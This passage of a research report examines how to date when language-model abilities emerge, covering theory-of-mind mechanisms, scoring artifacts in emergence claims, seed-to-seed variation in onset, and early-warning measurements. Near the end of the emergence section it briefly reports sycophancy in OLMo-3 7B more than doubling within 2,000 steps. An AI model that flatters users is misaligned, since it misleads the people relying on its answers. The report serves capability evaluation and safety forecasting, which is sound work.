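A model that passes a fair version of the test may do so without any mechanisms specific to reasoning about minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied this by comparing three tasks, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open post-trained model. In the first, Alice sees a food truck on a street and may or may not see it move. In the second, someone photographs the truck before or after it moves. In the third, a Python variable either keeps a copy of a list or changes along with it. In each task, the model has to report either an outdated value or the current one.

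The researchers studied attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output from a contrasting prompt and measured how far the answer shifted. One set of heads, in the later middle layers, responded to whether the belief, photograph or copy no longer matched the current state of things. Another set, mostly in later layers, retrieved the answer.

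Mostly the same attention heads mattered in all three tasks. For the heads that detect a difference, effects in the belief task and the code task correlated at about 0.9. A pattern of activity taken from the photograph task shifted answers about beliefs slightly more than one taken from the belief task, and a pattern from the code task worked three quarters as well. Transfer to the code task was weaker. Patterns from the belief and photograph tasks had less than 40% of the effect of the code task's own pattern, so the tasks may share only part of the mechanism.

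Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, reached a compatible result with sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models they studied hold the colour in a form that does not separate belief from reality, and select one or the other when they reach the question. After a few worked examples, OLMo 2 7B gave the believed colour 90% of the time and the real one 97%. At the end of pretraining, the same model had correctly answered only 4% of the false-belief passages without "thinks". One important difference between the tests is that the sentences in the 2026 paper state the belief outright, so the model does not have to infer it from what somebody saw.

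Steele and colleagues also found that three small models failed a test that did require this inference, while three models with about seven billion parameters passed it. But one of the small models scored 87% when given worked examples. The apparent size threshold therefore depended partly on how they posed the questions.

Whether general machinery counts against the capability depends on how the capability is defined. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish between giving the answers that people give and reaching them by the same kind of computation. Under the first standard, a model that reliably tracks what people believe has the capability even if it uses the same heads to track what photographs show. The second standard is harder to apply because psychologists disagree about how people track beliefs, but brain scans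 show a region that responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, which suggests that people use more specialised machinery.

The first standard usually applies when dating a capability, because Harding and Sharadin's definition requires reliable success, whatever parts of the model produce it. By that standard, the shared heads help explain how the model passes, while its failures with Marta are much stronger evidence that it lacks the capability. Sahin and colleagues do not claim that models lack machinery specific to beliefs, and their stories are simple enough that models could also pass by using other shortcuts.

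Their finding complicates the date, because a model might learn to detect outdated information from code long before it applies that skill to people. They studied only finished models, so they cannot say whether the heads appear in pretraining or sharpen later. Running the photograph and code tasks on the OLMo 2 checkpoints, alongside the belief passages, would be an easy way to start finding out.

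## How scoring and sampling can make gradual learning look sudden

A capability that improves slowly can seem to arrive all at once if the score gives no credit for partial success, or if nobody tested the intermediate checkpoints. Researchers call a sharp rise in measured performance after little visible progress "emergence", and they have argued since 2022 about how much of it comes from the way they measure.

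### The 2022 claim and the 2023 reply

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. On a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had much the same design, later beat chance at 540 billion weights. Nobody could have predicted such results by extending the curve for smaller models, which raised the worry that a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

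In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under one of two scores. One gives credit only when the whole answer matches the target, and the other only when the model rates the right option as the most probable. When they rescored the same GPT-3 answers to multiplication and addition problems by counting wrong tokens, the jump became a steady improvement. They also made small image-recognition networks appear to gain an ability suddenly by giving credit only for sets of images that a network had classified without a mistake.

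Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They noted that exact matching could hide gradual gains, and found that on six of the tasks, even among models too small to beat chance, larger ones assigned higher probability to the right answers. They thought exact matching was an incomplete explanation because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that models never gain abilities suddenly. In 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness as contested.

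### Across sizes and across checkpoints

Each point on Wei and colleagues' curves gives the score of a separate, fully trained model, so the curves can't show how an ability developed during any one model's training. If a model with 7 billion weights finishes training at 0% on a test and one with 175 billion finishes at 80%, the larger model's score may have risen gradually throughout training or jumped within a few hours.

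Emergence during training and emergence across model sizes are easy to confuse because both graphs have a flat stretch followed by a rise. But a graph across sizes usually has far fewer points. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could test had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion weights, so the last step is a 26-fold increase with no model in between. Finished models may also differ by luck, since training runs that use the same recipe sometimes differ in whether they learn an ability. To find out whether a model learned something suddenly, one has to test checkpoints from that model's own training.

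### Ten tokens in a row

The scoring effect is the same on either kind of graph. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting each token right, p | Average number right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right, p^10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
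| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

From the first row to the last, the average number of correct tokens rises by less than a quarter, while the exact-match score rises more than eightfold. The slope of p^10 is 10p^9, so raising p by one percentage point adds about 0.02 percentage points to the score when p is 0.5 and about 6 when p is 0.95.

Schaeffer and colleagues concede that tokens are not independent. For example, one forgotten carry can make several digits of a sum wrong. If errors cluster in the same answers, exact-match accuracy is higher than p^10. In the extreme case, where every answer is entirely right or entirely wrong, it equals p and the distortion disappears.

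With a typical learning curve, exact-match scoring delays the measured date more than it steepens the rise. If p follows the ability curve from the worked example, centred on step 20,000 with a scale of 5,000 steps, it climbs from 10% to 90% in about 22,000 steps. The exact-match score makes the same climb in about 16,000 steps, which is only somewhat steeper, but it crosses 50% at about step 33,200 instead of step 20,000. Exact matching alone would not make this curve look like a jump, but the curve would look like one if the test were also too small to detect the early successes or the checkpoints were too far apart to show the climb. Schaeffer and colleagues name both problems as further causes of apparent emergence.

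### When one wrong step is enough

Exact matching can still be a good score. A ten-step plan may fail in practice if one step is wrong, and someone worried about a network attack wants to know whether the model can complete it, not how many steps it gets right on average. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole plan works 35% of the time; at 99%, it works 90% of the time. The risk rises steeply between these points, even if the learning was gradual.

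Whether the threshold is the right one depends on what happens after a mistake. Suppose the model can notice a failed step and retry it once, with the same chance of success. A step that worked 90% of the time now works 99% of the time, because it fails only if both attempts fail. The chance of completing a ten-step plan rises from 35% to 90%. A test that stops at the first error would therefore understate what this model can do.

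A developer can use both scores. The share of correct steps gives an earlier warning, and Schaeffer and colleagues think scores of this kind are probably better for forecasting. The share of completed plans is more directly related to the harm. But a date based on one score should not be treated as a date for the other.

### What infants' daily records looked like with days removed

Developmental psychologists have measured how much sampling matters. In *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?* (2008), Adolph, Robinson and colleagues had the parents of 11 infants fill in a daily checklist of 32 motor skills, such as crawling or standing for three seconds without support. This gave 261 usable series, each following one skill in one infant. Only 15.7% showed a single abrupt change. In the rest, the skill came and went, with between 3 and 72 switches and an average of about 13. One infant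 stood up one day and stood every day afterwards, while another switched between standing and not standing 21 times over several weeks.

The researchers then deleted days from the records to simulate less frequent visits. With one observation a week, 51.2% of the uneven series looked like a single step from absent to present, and with one a month, 91.4% did. When observations were 30 days apart, the estimated onset differed from the daily estimate by 15 days on average, and 59% of the estimates were late.

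The parents' reports seem reliable. Most of the parents were academics or doctoral students, and in an earlier study of a similar checklist, home visits by researchers agreed with parents on 11 of 12 measures. Adolph and her co-authors suggest that infants learning a skill perform close to their limits, so their best effort meets the criterion on some days and not on others. If so, a steady improvement in the underlying ability could produce all the switching.

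Although sparse sampling can make gradual learning look sudden when the record is pass or fail, it can make sudden change look gradual when the record is a quantity, such as height. Growth charts based on occasional visits show children getting taller along a smooth curve. But when Michelle Lampl and colleagues measured infants daily, they found that the infants could grow as much as 1.65 centimetres in a day and then not at all for days or weeks.

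### Dating to an interval

Dating a capability to the first checkpoint that passes makes the date late by half the gap between checkpoints on average, which is about the size of the error in the infants' monthly records. Reporting the whole interval from the last fail to the first pass is more accurate, but it still assumes that the model changed only once.

If a model fails at one tested checkpoint and passes at the next, its result could have changed any odd number of times in between. For example, a model that failed at step 40,000 and passed at step 50,000 might also have passed at 42,000, failed at 45,000 and passed again at 48,000. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found this sort of fluctuation in false-belief scores when they tested every available checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B.

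Uneven spacing makes the problem worse late in training. Suppose someone saves checkpoints at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 128,000. The last interval is 64,000 steps, half the run. An ability that improved steadily from step 70,000 to 120,000 would be absent at one checkpoint and complete at the next. On a graph with a logarithmic step axis, this interval looks as wide as the one between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

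### Choosing an onset rule

The date also depends on the rule for converting a series of scores into a single point. Here are invented results for a test of 100 written answers, given every 10,000 steps:

| Step (thousands) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1% | 4% | 20% | 51% | 47% | 63% | 68% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Some common rules give these dates, with straight lines between checkpoints where a rule needs them:

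| Rule | Onset (step) |
|---|---|
| First pass: first checkpoint at 50% or more | 40,000 |
| Sustained pass: first checkpoint after which no score falls below 50% | 60,000 |
| 50% crossing | 39,700, and again at 51,900 |
| Midpoint of a fitted S-shaped curve | about 37,000 |
| 50% of total gain | 35,000 |
| 80% of total gain | 55,800 |

The drop from 51% to 47% is well within chance for 100 questions, yet it puts the sustained pass 20,000 steps after the first pass. The first pass tends to be too early when there are many checkpoints, because a model just below the pass mark has many opportunities to pass by luck. Requiring a sustained pass reduces this risk, but the date can be too late because a model just above the mark can fail by bad luck. Failing at the final checkpoint alone would leave the model with no onset date.

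A fitted curve uses every score, so it depends less on any one of them. But it assumes that the ability rises once, in a particular shape. The curve's midpoint here is at a score of about 35%, half its ceiling, so the midpoint doesn't show when the model could answer most of the questions.

Adolph and colleagues devised a rule for dating the onset of skills that come and go. Each day's score is 0.8 times the previous day's score, plus 1 if the infant showed the skill that day. With daily success, the score approaches 5. The skill counts as stable once the score passes 3.75, which takes seven successful days in a row starting from zero, and the onset is dated to the start of that rise. The rule tolerates an occasional bad day, but the researchers adjusted its settings until the results matched their own reading of example graphs.

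Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, use the point where change accelerates most. They compare the change over the next stretch of training with the change over the previous one and choose the step where the difference is greatest. In the invented scores, this is step 50,000, because the recovery from the dip is the sharpest turn. The rule helps find the start of a rise that one already has reason to believe in. However, it would also return a date for a very gentle curve, so the date is not evidence that anything happened suddenly.

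### Dates from a child's-eye view

Rules based on a share of total gain let researchers compare abilities scored on different scales. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) used one in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* to track BabyZWM, a model trained to predict video on 868 hours of recordings from cameras worn by young children. For each ability, they measured the rise from a floor (either chance or the score before training) to the best score at any checkpoint. They found how much of the training run the model needed to reach 50% and 80% of that rise.

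| Ability | 50% of gain | 80% of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Judging which of two points is further away | 3.3% of training | 4.6% |
| Predicting what happens when a hand moves objects | 5.4% | 8.7% |
| Tracking how points move between frames (optical flow) | 3.6% | 17.4% |
| Picking out whole objects (segmentation) | 12.6% | 69.8% |

When abilities are dated at 80% of the gain, the model seems to acquire intuitive physics, the second ability in the table, before optical flow, but the order reverses at 50%. Even the 80% order is uncertain, because the 95% interval for optical flow runs from 5.3% to 63.6% of training. The segmentation score was still rising at the end, so a longer run would probably have raised the maximum score and moved the date for segmentation later, even though the model's performance in the first run would be unchanged.

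Aw and colleagues caution that the order partly reflects the difficulty, scoring and ceilings of the benchmarks. The physics test, for example, counts a prediction as correct if it is closer to what happened than to the starting picture, and the finished model gets nearly everything right. A more demanding test might have put physics last. The test also leaves out object permanence, because the model processes only two frames at a time, so the results can't help settle when infants acquire it.

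### What a run of failures can rule out

A flat line at zero looks like strong evidence that an ability is absent. How strong depends on the number of trials. If a model's true success rate is r, the chance that it fails 40 independent trials in a row is (1 − r)^40. This equals 5% when r is about 0.072:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

If a model passes none of 40 trials, its true pass rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. The model would have to fail 299 trials in a row to bring this upper limit below 1%. With no passes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

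A small test set distorts the curve most when scores start very low. A model that gets each of ten tokens right 70% of the time gets the whole answer right 2.8% of the time, and a test of 40 questions will show no successes about one time in three. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems and found that even the smallest GPT-3 model was above chance, so the flat part of the published curve had come from using too few questions.

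A success rate of 7% may be harmless in a homework helper, but somebody who can recognise a working attack and try 40 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The 40 test trials also have to resemble what that person would do. Forty attempts at one problem limit the estimated success rate for that problem only. If the test instead makes one attempt at each of 40 problems, it limits the average rate, which could be low even if the model often solves a few of them.

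### Sudden change under a smooth average

The errors described so far mostly make gradual learning look sudden, but averaging can make sudden learning look gradual. Suppose a model learns 1,000 skills, each in a single step, at times spread evenly over training. Its average score will rise in almost a straight line, because each jump adds only a tenth of a percentage point. Training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, is also an average, taken over a huge variety of text, so it can fall smoothly while individual skills appear abruptly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) discusses some mathematical models in which this happens.

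Kangaslahti and colleagues looked for such hidden changes in a model learning to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways, the groups matched the position of the digit the model had to predict. But predicting a digit may also require carrying, so the loss on one example can fall at two different times for two reasons. They therefore split each change in loss by the direction in which the weights had moved. When they grouped the examples again, they also found a group for carrying.

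Other small models have shown sudden and gradual learning in the same run. In *In-Context Algebra* (2025), sharp drops in training loss coincided with specific skills, such as copying a fact from earlier in the problem. The drops came in the same order in runs with different random starting weights. Recognising identity elements and ruling out impossible answers came later, without a sharp transition. Loss is continuous, so pass/fail scoring can't have created the drops.

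Evidence from larger models is harder to interpret. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on MMLU and a Chinese exam benchmark. Accuracy stayed flat until training loss fell below a certain level, then began to rise. The probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, a continuous measure of prediction error, also began to improve at that point. This counts against the view that continuous scores always remove the abrupt start of improvement. But if the models answered with letters, as is usual for MMLU, the improvement may have started when they learned the answer format. Continuous scores remove the effect of a pass mark, but not the effect of task demands such as this format.

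*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, also disputes the 2023 reply, arguing that jumps remain in tasks such as modular arithmetic and French–English translation even after a change of metric. These comparisons are across model sizes, so they still don't show what happened during any one training run.

Accuracy on a single problem can also jump. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) plots a model's accuracy on individual problems during reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. On some problems that the model mastered late, accuracy rose from low to high within a short stretch of training. Acquiring a missing skill would produce such a jump, but the p^10 effect could account for part of it, since a problem that takes many steps is scored only on its final answer. The model eventually learned all the plotted problems, so the plot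 can't show how many others improved slowly or not at all.

### Checking a claim of suddenness

The easiest check is to rescore the same outputs with a measure that gives partial credit, such as the number of correct tokens or the log probability of the right answer. If the jump disappears, the model was probably improving beforehand, although its usefulness may still have risen sharply. If the jump remains, it helps to check a second continuous measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looked for simultaneous breaks in several measures, including word length and vocabulary. Agreement is more convincing when the measures are less closely related than those two, which both describe the text a model writes.

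More checkpoints inside the interval are better still. With closer spacing, a gradual rise will show up as a slope, while a real jump will still fall between two neighbouring checkpoints. The researcher can then report how long the score took to go from 10% to 90% of its total gain. This duration is easier to interpret than the emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues borrowed from BIG-Bench. That score divides the total change by the typical change between neighbouring models, so if it were applied to checkpoints, adding more of them to the flat stretches before and after the rise would increase it.

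The flat stretch needs enough trials to rule out a low but real success rate, and the graph should show the lowest rate those trials could detect. Choosing the task and the score before looking at the results also helps. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes tens of thousands of possible curves, and a few would show a jump by chance.

Finally, the researcher should compare the date of the jump with the training schedule. Sycophancy in OLMo-3 7B more than doubled within 2,000 steps, but this happened when its developers added data containing instructions. The rise may well have been real, but it is poor evidence that a model trained on an unchanging mixture of text would have changed so quickly.

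## Repeated training runs and the element of chance in onset

Psychologists studying when infants start to search for hidden objects test a group of infants and can report the age at which half of them succeed. A date for a language model's ability usually comes from a single training run, which is like a study of one infant. If the ability appeared at step 40,000, we can't tell from that run alone whether a second run with the same setup would produce it at step 38,000, at step 90,000 or never.

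### What a seed changes

Training uses random numbers to set the starting weights and shuffle the text. A program generates these numbers from a seed that the researcher chooses, so changing the seed gives a new run of the same recipe.

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 new models, using nine new seeds for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million weights. With the original models, there are ten runs per size, each with 154 checkpoints. Average accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, apart from two of the 410M runs. But runs with similar averages often gave different answers to the same question. On two sets of science questions, agreement between runs was about 0.5 for most of training, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

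Random differences in either the starting weights or the data order are enough to make runs differ. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes a test with a 300-million-weight model that varied only the starting weights, only the data order, or both. Final loss varied by nearly the same amount in all three cases, with a standard deviation of 0.007 to 0.008. That is tiny, but two runs with the same average loss can still differ in whether they have learned to add.

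### Runs that fall into two clusters

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained enough small transformers, the design behind most current language models, to see the whole range of outcomes. They used 200 random seeds per model size for addition and 250 for counting. The addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on adding 40-digit numbers. The counting models were trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and had to produce sequences of 60. A model could pass only if it had learned a procedure that works beyond the lengths it was trained on.

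At many sizes, the runs split into a failing cluster and a succeeding one. The most common addition score jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs that scored above 20% mostly rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs.

Suppose 40% of training runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next, and that successful runs score 90% and failed runs 5%. The average score rises from 39% to 56%, while the median score jumps from 5% to 90%. Someone who trains one model at each size has a 36% chance of seeing a jump, a 16% chance of seeing a collapse and a 48% chance of seeing no change.

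Size still sets a lower limit. Addition runs first succeeded at three layers when depth was varied, and at two attention heads per layer when width was varied. No one-layer model learned to count beyond its training length, however wide it was. But these minimum sizes were well below those at which most runs succeeded, so a graph with one run per size can greatly overstate how large a model has to be.

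Zhao and colleagues also checked whether exact-match scoring had created the two clusters. They took the highest token loss in each answer and averaged these values over the test. The clusters remained under this continuous score, which makes the scoring explanation less likely, although a continuous score can still be steep enough to split one broad group in two.

These experiments compare finished models of different sizes. They show that luck affects whether a model learns a skill, but they don't test whether it affects when the model learns it. Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more training.

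### Eighty versions of one pretrained model

Because training a large model from scratch 80 times would be very expensive, Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a finished base model with half a billion weights, and replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones. They then trained the whole model on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 different sets of random weights for each mixture.

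When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored close to 0%. With 10%, the runs split into one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or above. With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or better.

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a model that scores near 0% isn't producing valid answers. The split at 10% is therefore mainly between runs that learned the answer format and runs that did not. In the worked example's terms, chance affected *d*, the ability to handle the format, and the runs may have differed much less in *c*, the knowledge the questions test. Testing the same runs with completions would be a good way to check this.

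The clusters also appeared in the models' loss on MMLU, and for the runs trained with 10% MMLU, a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). Overall training loss formed one smooth group. Among the runs trained with 5% MMLU, clusters appeared in MMLU loss but not in accuracy, because nearly all of those runs scored about zero. However, MMLU loss still depends on the model's ability to handle the lettered format.

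A larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, consistently reached chance or better with 10% MMLU data. This could be due to its size or to its additional training, since it made five passes through its data and the smaller model made only two.

The 80 runs with replaced upper weights are weak evidence of how much full pretraining runs would differ. They all inherited the rest of their weights from the same completed run, which had already learned far more than the new data could teach, so they measure the role of chance in relearning. Full runs could vary more, because they can also diverge early in training, or less, if damaging a trained model causes failures that ordinary training would not.

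### When ten Pythia runs learn the same task

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the ten Pythia runs at each size to study when abilities appear. One task gives the model a string of numbers, then repeats the string without its last number, which the model has to supply. The other tasks are completing a word that appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and naming the person who receives something in a sentence about John and Mary.

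A model has the ability if it gives the right token the highest probability at the final checkpoint. The researchers then find the first checkpoint that passes this test and date the onset to the midpoint between that checkpoint and the previous one. Checkpoints after step 1,000 are 1,000 steps apart, so this date could be wrong by up to 500 steps either way.

Some of the smaller models never learned to copy the string, but all ten runs at 160M and all ten at 410M did. Runs of the same size that learned it did so at points scattered through training. Larger models learned earlier on average, and the other three tasks showed the same trend. Ten successes in ten runs are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for a series of failed trials.

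Baherwani and colleagues attribute the scatter to the starting weights. But each new Pythia seed also changed which pieces of text appeared together in a batch, so these runs can't separate the two causes.

### Moving attention patterns back in time

A sharp rise between two checkpoints could come from the scoring or from a change in how the model works. To find out which, Baherwani and colleagues transferred part of the later checkpoint's processing to the earlier one.

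For each token in a text, an attention head computes what share of its information to take from each earlier token, and these shares make up its attention pattern. The researchers ran the prompt through the checkpoint just after onset and recorded every head's pattern. They then ran the same prompt through the checkpoint just before onset, replacing the pattern of one head at a time with the recorded one. Everything else, including the information the head carried, still came from the earlier checkpoint. Finally, they replaced the patterns of the 16 heads whose replacement had most raised the probability of the right answer.

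This closed most of the performance gap between the two checkpoints. In the copying task, one of the important heads had learned to attend to the previous token, and another to the place in the first string that the model needed to copy. Before onset, both had spread their attention almost evenly. The earlier checkpoint could apparently use the right information once its heads attended to the right place.

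This is good evidence that some jumps reflect a real change in mechanism, since a strict pass mark would not create new attention patterns. It doesn't show the change was instantaneous, because 1,000 Pythia steps cover about two billion tokens. The probability of the right answer can also rise steeply while its log odds grow steadily. If the log odds climb evenly from −4 to 4, the probability goes from 2% to 98%, with most of the rise in the middle.

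The researchers chose the 16 heads and measured their effect on the same prompt, which may exaggerate it. Choosing the heads on some prompts and testing them on others would be fairer. An experiment with small models gives some independent support. The researchers used a made-up task with a known correct attention pattern and pushed the heads towards that pattern during training. The models then learned smoothly and almost at once, without the usual long plateau.

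### One prompt and a search that assumes no reversals

Baherwani and colleagues used a single prompt for each task in their main analysis because different prompts for the same task had different onsets, which made the important heads harder to find. Each onset date therefore applies to one prompt, and some of the variation between runs may come from quirks of that prompt. Onsets might vary less if they were defined as the point when a run could copy, say, half of 100 different strings.

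A comparison across seven of the 410M runs tested whether different strings relied on the same heads. For an average pair of strings, 23% of the heads in either top-16 list appeared in both, compared with about 5% expected by chance. In one run, the overlap was only 7%. The strings seem to share part of a mechanism, but a single onset date would not describe them all.

To save time, the researchers found each onset by binary search. They tested a checkpoint near the middle of the list, then searched the earlier half if it passed or the later half if it failed. About eight tests are enough for 154 checkpoints, but the method assumes that a model never loses an ability it has gained.

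Suppose a model passes from step 20,000 onwards, except for a lapse between steps 60,000 and 70,000. The search starts near step 66,000, finds a failure and looks only at later checkpoints. It dates the onset to about step 70,000, which is 50,000 steps too late. Such errors always make the date later than the true first pass. They would also make onsets look more scattered, because lapses would affect only some runs. If a model had the ability for a while but lost it by the end of training, the method would count the ability as never learned.

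Baherwani and colleagues write that they verified the assumption, but they give no figures, and it may not hold in general. In the same family of runs, van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410M. At 410M, the two unusual runs had sudden drops in performance. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that models' answers switched between right and wrong across checkpoints, and that some correct solutions were missing from the final model. None of this shows that the four simple Pythia tasks reversed. For small models, one can avoid the assumption by testing every checkpoint, as *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) did with all 154 checkpoints of nine 14M runs.

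### Parts that arrive on schedule

Some model components appear at about the same time in every run. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked heads that attend to the previous token in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. These heads appeared around step 1,000 in every run, slightly earlier in larger models, although their position in the network varied. The study used few checkpoints after step 1,000, so it could have missed some variation, but onsets scattered throughout training would have been obvious.

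Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help predict that the token that followed it will come next. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), their onset varied by only about 2% to 16% across three seeds, depending on the batch size and the length of the training texts.

The difference may arise because these heads help with almost any text, so every run trains them constantly. Copying a long string requires several heads to work together on a less common task.

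*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) disputes that onset is unpredictable. Dong used the time at which previous-token heads formed to predict the onset of induction heads in six other models, with a median error of 5%. But five of these were versions of Pythia trained on deduplicated text and the sixth was a larger Pythia, so Dong did not test the method on repeated runs of one recipe with different random seeds. The result is also compatible with the finding that onset is unpredictable, since an onset may be impossible to predict before a run starts but predictable once its first stage has happened.

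### How often the model practises

When an ability emerges also depends on how often the model practices it during training. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with examples of two invented tasks. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was to add them in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The frequency of the examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

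Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, and within a run, models learned more frequent tasks first. The researchers also varied the spacing of examples while keeping the total the same, comparing one example in every batch with, for instance, 100 examples every 100 batches. Long gaps led to worse performance.

Their explanation is that a small model partly learns the rare task from each example, then loses what it learned while training on common text. A larger model has enough capacity to learn the common text well, so its errors there become small, and the resulting updates are weak and disturb the rare skill less. They examined the neurons most involved in the comparison task. In the 20M model, updates from common text often overlapped with the changes the task needed, while in the 1B model there was almost no overlap.

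If Huang and colleagues are right, a small model near the limit may gain and lose a skill repeatedly, so a binary search can't reliably date its onset. The random order of the data could also matter, because some seeds might leave longer gaps between rare examples than others. Huang and colleagues set these gaps deliberately and did not measure how much ordinary shuffling contributes. They also tested only two artificial tasks, and they describe the results as supporting evidence rather than a full account of why model size helps.

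Differences in training data complicate comparisons of when models learn a skill. If one model learns a skill after 100 billion tokens and another after 200 billion, the second may have taken longer only because its data had half as many relevant examples per token. When researchers can count those examples, they should report the count next to the date.

### Reporting a distribution

With several runs, the result is a set of onsets. Here are invented results for ten runs of 143,000 steps:

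| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset (thousands of steps) | 22 | 31 | 35 | 40 | 48 | 57 | 75 | 110 | none | none |

A good summary would be that eight of the ten runs acquired the ability, with a median onset of 52,500 steps and the middle half of the runs between 35,000 and 110,000. The median counts the two unsuccessful runs, which statisticians call censored, as later than step 143,000, because they might have acquired the ability with more training. Leaving them out would move the median to 44,000 and make the ability seem to emerge earlier and more reliably than it did. When Dong doubled the length of some experiments with censored runs, the medians that had included those runs were exactly right, while medians of the successful runs alone had been 15% to 19% too low.

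The number of runs that succeed is worth reporting even when all of them do. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) gives medians and interquartile ranges, and states that all 3,200 of its simulated cases reached the criterion at each depth. When there are few runs, a plot of the individual onsets is even better, because a median can fall between two clusters, where no onset occurred.

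### When there is only one run

Developers are unlikely to train a frontier model ten times to measure how much an ability's onset varies. They can still date the ability in the one run they did, but they should not treat that date as a property of the training recipe.

Repeating smaller runs can show which results vary with the random seed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) relies mostly on single runs because of their cost, but it repeats one comparison between two recipes with three seeds, using models with three billion weights. One recipe consistently improved average performance, by 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points. Its effect on a grammar benchmark ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so a single run could have given the wrong sign.

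Training several small models can reveal an ability that becomes more likely as models grow. If one small model in 20 learns a skill, a developer who trains only one will probably miss it, even though most larger models may learn it. Small runs can't show when a large model will learn the skill, because size changes both the chance of learning it and the average onset.

Another option is to restart the large run from a checkpoint with the remaining data in a different order, and train only through the stretch where the ability appeared. This takes much less compute than a full repeat, but it measures only the chance variation that arises after the checkpoint. Even if the restarted runs agree, the onset might still depend on the starting weights or the early data.

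For a dangerous ability, the earliest plausible onset matters more than the median. In the invented results, the median is 52,500 steps, but one run had the ability by step 22,000. An eleventh run of the same recipe would have a 1 in 11 chance of gaining the ability earlier than all ten. A developer who started testing shortly before the median would have been too late for five of the ten runs.

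## Measurements inside the model before behaviour changes

A behavioural test can detect an ability only once the ability affects what a model writes or the probabilities it assigns to text. A developer who wants an earlier warning can examine the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. In one very small network, researchers found an ability building up while the test score stayed flat. The evidence from language models is weaker, partly because reading information out of a model is easier than showing that the model uses it.

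### How a linear probe works

At each layer, a language model represents each token by a list of numbers called activations. In a model with seven billion weights, the list is typically about 4,000 numbers long. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about the text from this list, such as whether a word is a noun. A linear probe multiplies each activation h by a weight w and adds up the results, plus a constant b:

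score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

A score above zero means "noun". The researcher fits the probe's weights w and bias b to labelled examples, without changing the model, and then tests the probe on new examples. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far a word's activations lie along it.

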